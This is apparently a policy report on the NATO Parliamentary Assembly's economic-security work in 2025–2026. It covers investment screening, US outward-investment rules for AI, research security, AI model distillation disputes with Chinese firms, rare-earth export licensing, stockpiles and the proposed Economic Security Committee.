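Wingtech bought Nexperia before the Netherlands had a general screening law. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at the company, fearing that its owner would move technology and production to China. Beijing responded by halting exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the minister suspended the order in November. The European Parliament now wants authorities to keep monitoring companies after an investment. The Dutch experience suggests they would also need to plan for Chinese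 retaliation.

### Money going out

Rules on outward investment are newer, and the case for them is less obvious because China has plenty of money. The American argument is that investors also bring advice, contacts and credibility. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong, also at Georgetown, found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of the total. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, including an unknown share from other investors.

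The US Treasury's rule on outward investment took effect in January 2025 and covers chips, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It bans some deals and requires investors to report others within 30 days of closing. CFIUS examines deals one by one, but under the outward rule investors must work out for themselves which category a deal falls into.

For AI, the category depends partly on the computing power used in training. An American may not invest in a Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must report deals involving models trained with at least 10²³ operations but not enough to fall under the ban. The ban would cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a model of any size built only for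 military use. Most purchases of publicly traded shares are exempt, so a large amount of American money can still reach these companies, although small shareholders rarely provide much besides money.

Congress put the programme into law in December 2025, adding hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing and extending the rules to countries including Russia and Iran. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the detailed regulations.

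The EU has no law for screening outward investment. In January 2025 the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021, and report the results by the end of June 2026. Two weeks before that deadline, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a screening framework "as soon as possible". It also insisted that any measures be targeted and based on evidence, which the member states' reports could help provide. The Assembly's 2024 request on outward investment is now law in the United States, while the EU is still gathering information.

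### Research cooperation

Investment law does not cover joint research papers, and export controls often do not either, because they generally exempt basic research and published results. In 2022 a group of European news organisations searched more than 350,000 papers and found nearly 3,000 since 2000 that European researchers had written with colleagues at Chinese military institutions. These made up less than 1% of Europe's scientific work with China, and most involved the National University of Defense Technology, to which Cadence illegally sold its software.

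The Assembly's Science and Technology Committee took up research security this year. According to the original plan, which the Assembly published under the name of Icelandic legislator Thordis Kolbrun Reykfjord Gylfadottir, research security is mainly a national responsibility, but the Alliance's knowledge is "only as strongly protected as its weakest link". Gylfadottir proposed looking for measures that legislators could take without giving up academic freedom or scientific diplomacy.

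The report then passed to the British legislator Stuart Anderson. The Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van de Voorjaarszitting 2026 in Vilnius* (2026), the Dutch parliament's account of the spring session, lists him as the author and gives the title as *Safeguarding Allied Research and Innovation*. The report was due for adoption at the Annual Session in Berlin, where, according to NATO (2026), Secretary General Mark Rutte addressed delegates on 23 November.

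Anderson's subject is difficult because scientists often cannot tell what their work will be used for. Kalushi (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, explains that early research has no fixed application and that its military potential may become clear only later. A method for coordinating warehouse robots could later be used to direct a swarm of drones. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, funds only civilian projects, but this does not prevent a partner from using the results for military purposes.

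The EU mostly leaves these judgements to universities. Its governments adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024, and the subtitle of the European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026) refers to raising awareness and building resilience. Leaving decisions to universities protects academic freedom, and universities know their projects better than a ministry would. But a small university may have nobody who can read Chinese or trace a laboratory's military ties, and it may need the partner's money.

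### Distillation

A company can also learn from a rival's AI model without any contact with its developers. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to predict the answers word by word. A developer with full access to the stronger model could also train its own to match the probability the stronger model gives to each possible next word. Paying customers usually see only the finished text, which contains less information but can still pass on much of a model's skill at programming or step-by-step reasoning. The developer still needs chips to train its model, but avoids much of the work of discovering what good answers look like.

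In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September, The Next Web reported, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had already said in talks in July, according to Reuters, that distillation is a standard technique. They are right, and American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI object to the use of their models to build competitors, which their terms of service restrict. Those terms are contractual, and a California court would struggle to enforce them against a company in Hangzhou.

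Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies can block suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but they cannot stop selling the models' answers, which are their product.

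## Trade disputes, raw materials and cooperation with the European Union in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the committee worried mainly that China would obtain Western technology. By 2025 it also feared that the Allies would weaken one another. That spring Donald Trump raised tariffs on steel, cars and most other goods from Europe. Canada, which also faced new American tariffs, retaliated with its own, and the EU prepared to do the same. In May, members meeting in Dayton, Ohio, discussed the Dutch senator Bart Kroon's draft of the committee's general report. In it he warned that tariff wars could "open new opportunities for powerful countries like China", according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO Assembly calls for decisive action on cyberattacks and disinformation, stronger partnerships* (2025).

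Exporters who lose American customers look for others, and China is one of the largest markets. A government whose exporters depend on Chinese buyers has more to lose by refusing a Chinese investment or copying an American export control. Canada, for example, had matched the American tariff of 100% on Chinese electric cars in 2024. In January 2026, while its exporters faced American tariffs, it agreed to admit up to 49,000 of those cars a year at a tariff of about 6%, and China agreed to lower its duties on Canadian canola.

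That same month, Trump threatened eight European Allies with tariffs for opposing an American takeover of Greenland, then dropped the threat within days. A month earlier, the Brussels think tank Bruegel had argued in *From strategy to doctrine* (2025) that the EU must plan for coercion by the United States as well as China.

### Openness and security in Kroon's report

The committee adopted the final report in Ljubljana on 11 October 2025. *Geo-economic Fragmentation* (Kroon, 2025) describes a growing rift between economists, who warn about the cost of abandoning open trade, and security thinkers, who fear that trade has made their countries vulnerable. Kroon thinks both have a point, because too many restrictions make a country poorer, while relying on one foreign supplier for a vital material leaves its armed forces exposed. Paying for a second supplier is a kind of insurance, which he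 considers most worthwhile when the first supplier is a strategic competitor.

Kroon defends free trade more warmly than most security reports do, and complains that current debate neglects its benefits. He wants to keep trade open among Allies and be more careful with rivals. But he also wants more "strategic autonomy" for the Alliance, and especially for Europe, and these aims can conflict. For example, a rule that favours European arms makers gives Europe more autonomy but is also a trade barrier against American, British and Turkish ones.

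Kroon's starting point, a "generalised retreat" from the ambition to integrate the world economy further, needs some qualification. Szczepański (2025), a researcher for the European Parliament, finds some signs that supply chains are shifting towards friendly countries, but no broad retreat from globalisation itself. Both could be right, because ambitions can change before trade does.

Kroon recommends that NATO create a Partnership for Essential Raw Materials, re-establish an Economic Security Committee and work more closely with the OECD on standards. He also wants governments to attract private investment in defence industries across more regions and to require exporters to check who ultimately uses their military and dual-use goods.

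### The 10% estimate

Kroon writes that in the most extreme cases some countries could lose as much as 10% of their output. In the published summary he attributes this only to "economic models". The figure most likely comes from a 2023 staff paper by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose definition of geo-economic fragmentation he quotes. The paper reported that trade restrictions alone could reduce world output by 0.2% to 7%. If countries also stopped sharing technology, some could lose 8 to 12% of their output, because they would learn less from one another and become less productive. The IMF's *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation* repeats the 7% figure and equates it to about $7.4 trillion.

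The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) gives a similar, newer estimate, with a loss of 10.7% for countries outside the main geopolitical blocs and 6.4% for the world. The consultancy NERA built the model, which covers 40 countries and 30 industries. Its economists assume that tariffs rise and that productivity falls as money moves less freely across borders, then calculate how the damage spreads between industries.

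Fragmentation is still far from causing losses this large. The Forum puts its present cost at $213 billion to $307 billion a year, roughly a quarter of 1% of world output. The countries the Forum expects to suffer most are mostly outside NATO, so the 10% figure is a poor guide to what an Ally might lose. The EconPol policy report *Rethinking Geoeconomics* is more useful for European countries. In its simulations, Europe loses most if the EU brings production home and cuts itself off from world trade, though splitting world trade into Eastern and Western blocs also does large and permanent damage. This supports Kroon's preference for adding suppliers rather than cutting imports.

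### Resolution 500

The committee unanimously approved Kroon's report and draft resolution, according to the Dutch parliament's account of the session, *Verslag van de jaarvergadering 2025 te Ljubljana* (Staten-Generaal, 2026). The full Assembly adopted the draft as Resolution 500 on 13 October 2025, and the text appears in its *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2025* (2025).

The Assembly warns that China uses its economic leverage to create dependencies, and that its tools for coercion have become "more sophisticated, targeted and institutionalised". In 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, Lithuanian goods disappeared from China's customs system, though Beijing never announced a sanction. China's newer method is a written licensing law that looks much like the Allies' own export controls.

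One of the 19 requests that Resolution 500 makes to governments and parliaments is to avoid trade wars "among friends and Allies", because these could strengthen states with different values. But the Assembly also welcomes the trade framework that the EU and the United States had agreed that summer, under which most European exports faced an American tariff of 15%. The text needed votes from delegates on both sides, and 15% was lower than the tariffs Trump had threatened.

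The Assembly asks governments to give companies reasons to comply with export controls, including criminal penalties for violations. Its emphasis has moved from coordinating the rules, as in Resolution 493, to making companies follow them. Resolution 500 mentions neither semiconductors nor AI. Two of its requests are about food, an important subject for Kroon's party, the farmers' party BBB.

The Assembly also wants NATO to work with the EU on industry, technology and infrastructure, and the EU to include the nine Allies that are not EU members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Turkey and Norway. These Allies are concerned about rules such as those of SAFE, the EU's €150 billion loan scheme for arms purchases, which generally limits parts from most outside countries to 35% of a product's cost. Britain's talks on fuller access collapsed in November 2025 over the entry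 fee, but Canada reached a deal days later.

### How an export licence can stop a factory

Manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium, a rare-earth metal, to neodymium magnets to keep them magnetic when hot. These magnets go into the small motors that move missiles' steering fins and into electric car motors. China refines nearly all the world's dysprosium.

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for dysprosium, six other rare earths and magnets containing them. Chinese magnet makers had to tell the commerce ministry who would use the magnets and for what, and could not ship them until the ministry decided, which could take 45 working days. A missing magnet costing a few dollars can stop a car assembly line, because the motor does not work without it. Many car factories keep only a few weeks' stock, and finding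 a new supplier takes much longer because there are few refineries outside China and the customer has to test the new magnets.

Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it ran short of magnets. In June, Europe's association of car-parts makers reported that several production lines had stopped. China had not banned magnet exports, so it could say that it was merely processing applications.

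Licensing also gives Beijing more choice than a ban, because officials can approve a carmaker quickly and leave an arms maker waiting, or favour one country over another. The applications show them which Western companies depend on which parts. Birenbaum and Pup write in *Why NATO Should Pivot Toward Economic Security* (2026) that Europe's aerospace and defence industry has warned that production could stall, and that China dominates the supply of most of the 12 materials NATO considers critical for defence.

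### Stockpiles, mines and the EU

NATO published that list in December 2024. It includes rare earths, gallium, germanium, tungsten and titanium. The list came out of NATO's *Defence-Critical Supply Chain Security Roadmap* (2026), which defence ministers had endorsed six months earlier. The roadmap also covers stockpiling, recycling and finding substitutes. NATO was already working on minerals when Kroon proposed a raw materials partnership.

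The closest thing to that partnership is a memorandum that twelve Allies signed at NATO's Ankara summit in July 2026. It covers buying, storing and transporting shared stocks of critical materials. The signatories were Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Turkey. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, which have some of the Alliance's largest arms industries, did not sign. The memorandum is also narrower than Kroon wanted, because he had asked the Allies to align their economic policies on raw materials as well.

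A stockpile would have helped in the dysprosium case because the factories mostly needed to get through a delay of weeks or months. It helps less if a supplier refuses to sell for years, because only new mines and refineries can replace that supply. Canada is the obvious place for them within the Alliance. It has reserves of all 12 materials and refines ten of them, according to the NATO Association of Canada, but produces far less than it could.

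The EU has more money and legal power to secure raw materials than NATO does. Its Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 aims to limit imports from any single outside country to 65% of the EU's supply of each strategic material by 2030. The consultancy Rasmussen Global, founded by a former NATO Secretary General, concludes that the act has failed to reduce Europe's exposure substantially. The European Commission accepted that it needed to move faster and published its *RESourceEU Action Plan* (2025) in December 2025. Rasmussen Global calls the plan a step forward but finds it too modest and poorly coordinated. The Finnish Minerals Group's *MEPs steps up their approach to critical raw materials* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament's industry committee backed further support for mining, processing and recycling projects.

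### The proposed Economic Security Committee

Kroon and the Assembly want NATO to "reestablish" an Economic Security Committee. The earlier body, called the Economic Committee, dated from 1957 and grew out of a report by the foreign ministers of Canada, Italy and Norway, who wanted the Allies to take Article 2 of the treaty more seriously. Government economists used it mainly to compare assessments of the Soviet economy, Western trade with the communist countries and the cost of defence. CoCom handled export controls. NATO closed the committee in 2010, when it cut the number of its committees. By then the Soviet economy no longer existed, and other organisations did most of the economic analysis that governments wanted.

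The new committee would monitor economic trends, assess threats and coordinate the Allies' economic security strategies. Several organisations already do some of this, but the EU does not include the United States, Britain, Canada or Turkey, only six Allies are in the G7, and the OECD does not plan for war. The best argument for the proposal is that NATO knows which weapons its defence plans require and has secure channels for discussing them. Its staff could work out, for example, how many months of missile production the Allies would lose if China stopped selling dysprosium, and tell every Ally.

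Coordinating policy would be harder than sharing such estimates. The European Commission negotiates tariffs for the 23 Allies in the EU, so those Allies' delegates at NATO could not agree to change them. National governments decide on export licences and most investments. NATO also takes decisions by consensus, so one government can block a joint position.

The membership problem applies to NATO too. Japan and South Korea matter more for chips than most Allies do, and neither is a member. Four EU countries (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) are also outside the Alliance. In June 2026 NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, called cooperation with the EU essential (NATO, 2026), but the long dispute between Turkey and Cyprus still limits the exchange of classified information between the two organisations.

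In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of 8 July 2026, Allied leaders did not take up the proposal. A committee that only analysed supply risks would still be worth having and would need no new powers over trade, but if it were expected to settle trade policy, it would probably spend its time on disputes it could not resolve.

### Different views of China

The Allies have different interests in China. Hungary received 44% of Chinese direct investment in Europe in 2023, much of it for battery and car factories, while Lithuania was still recovering from its dispute with Beijing. Birenbaum and Pup report that the United States pressed other Allies in June 2026 to remove Huawei equipment from their telephone networks. The Assembly tried to address these different interests in a May 2025 declaration, which asked NATO's leaders to reduce dependence on China while looking for "opportunities for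 constructive dialogue with Beijing".

NATO's official language on China grew harsher over several years. In 2019 its leaders saw both opportunities and challenges. By 2021 they wrote only of challenges, and in 2024 they called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war in Ukraine. The EU, which had earlier described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival, has since followed. Its governments now describe China as a "key enabler" of Russia's aggression and "a critical long-term strategic challenge", according to chinaobservers' *The Evolution of the EU and NATO Discourse on China* (2026).

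Michael Malinconi, who wrote the chinaobservers article, sees this as a convergence between the EU and NATO. That holds for NATO's wording up to 2024, but neither the Ankara declaration nor the one from the summit in The Hague a year earlier mentions China. In *Assessing Ankara*, Gisclon (2026) calls the latest omission controversial but does not identify who wanted it. The declaration has only six points, and the Allies wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump, so the omission may reflect caution as much as disagreement about China. NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept, which is critical of China, remains in effect.

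Not naming China may have little practical effect, since NATO can still buy tungsten. But to agree on a joint strategy on economic security, the Allies would have to name the country they want to depend on less, and their leaders have now twice avoided doing so.

### Private money, standards and export controls

Kroon's recommendation on private capital has had the clearest follow-up. On 7 July 2026, the leaders of Canada, Albania, Belgium, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg, Romania, Turkey and Ukraine announced in the *Declaration on the Defence Security and Resilience Bank* (2026) that they intended to found a bank that would use public backing to attract private money for defence projects. Rob Murray, a leading promoter of the idea, had presented it to the committee in Ljubljana nine months earlier. He was already campaigning for it by then, so the committee did not originate it. None of the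 Alliance's five largest economies has joined the project, which will limit how much the bank can lend unless some of them do.

At Ankara the Allies also launched a single contact point for companies that want to sell to NATO, and endorsed a package to help new technology reach the armed forces, according to NATO (2026). In the declaration they promised to adopt "powerful AI models" and to keep removing barriers to defence trade. They had already made the trade promise at The Hague, before the committee finished its report, so the repeated promise is not evidence of the committee's influence.

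The declaration does not mention the OECD or export controls. The Assembly can do some of the work of building closer ties with the OECD itself, because its members can take part in the OECD's network of legislators without waiting for governments. Export controls have kept changing, but mostly through national decisions such as the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power.

### The 2026 programme and the Berlin session

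The committee returned to minerals in 2026 with a report by Phil Brickell, a British legislator. Its abstract in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Looking ahead to 2026* describes reliance on foreign suppliers as a threat to the economy and to the Allies' ability to make more weapons. Brickell planned to examine national laws on supply chains, support for domestic mining, and deposits in Allied and partner countries. His emphasis on mines and manufacturing goes beyond the stockpiles that 12 Allies agreed on in Ankara.

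The abstract does not mention China, which any serious account of the subject has to cover. It also leaves open how to fund mines that may lose money when China sells at low prices. Western mining companies have closed because of such prices before, and a new mine may need a guaranteed price or a long-term buyer as well as a subsidy.

The committee's two other reports that year were less directly about China. Kroon examined the economic effects of raising defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, the goal the Allies had set in The Hague. Neal Dunn, an American congressman, wrote about energy security and NATO's fuel pipelines.

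All three reports were due for a vote at the Annual Session in Berlin in November 2026. The Assembly does not seem to have published the committee's decisions yet. The four-day meeting focused on Russia's war in Ukraine and Europe's ability to defend itself, according to Euronews' *Berlin* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Rutte stresses NATO progress in Parliamentary Assembly speech* (2026) reports that Rutte spoke about defence investment, industrial production, Ukraine and resilience, and reminded delegates that "the power of the purse is the purview of parliaments".
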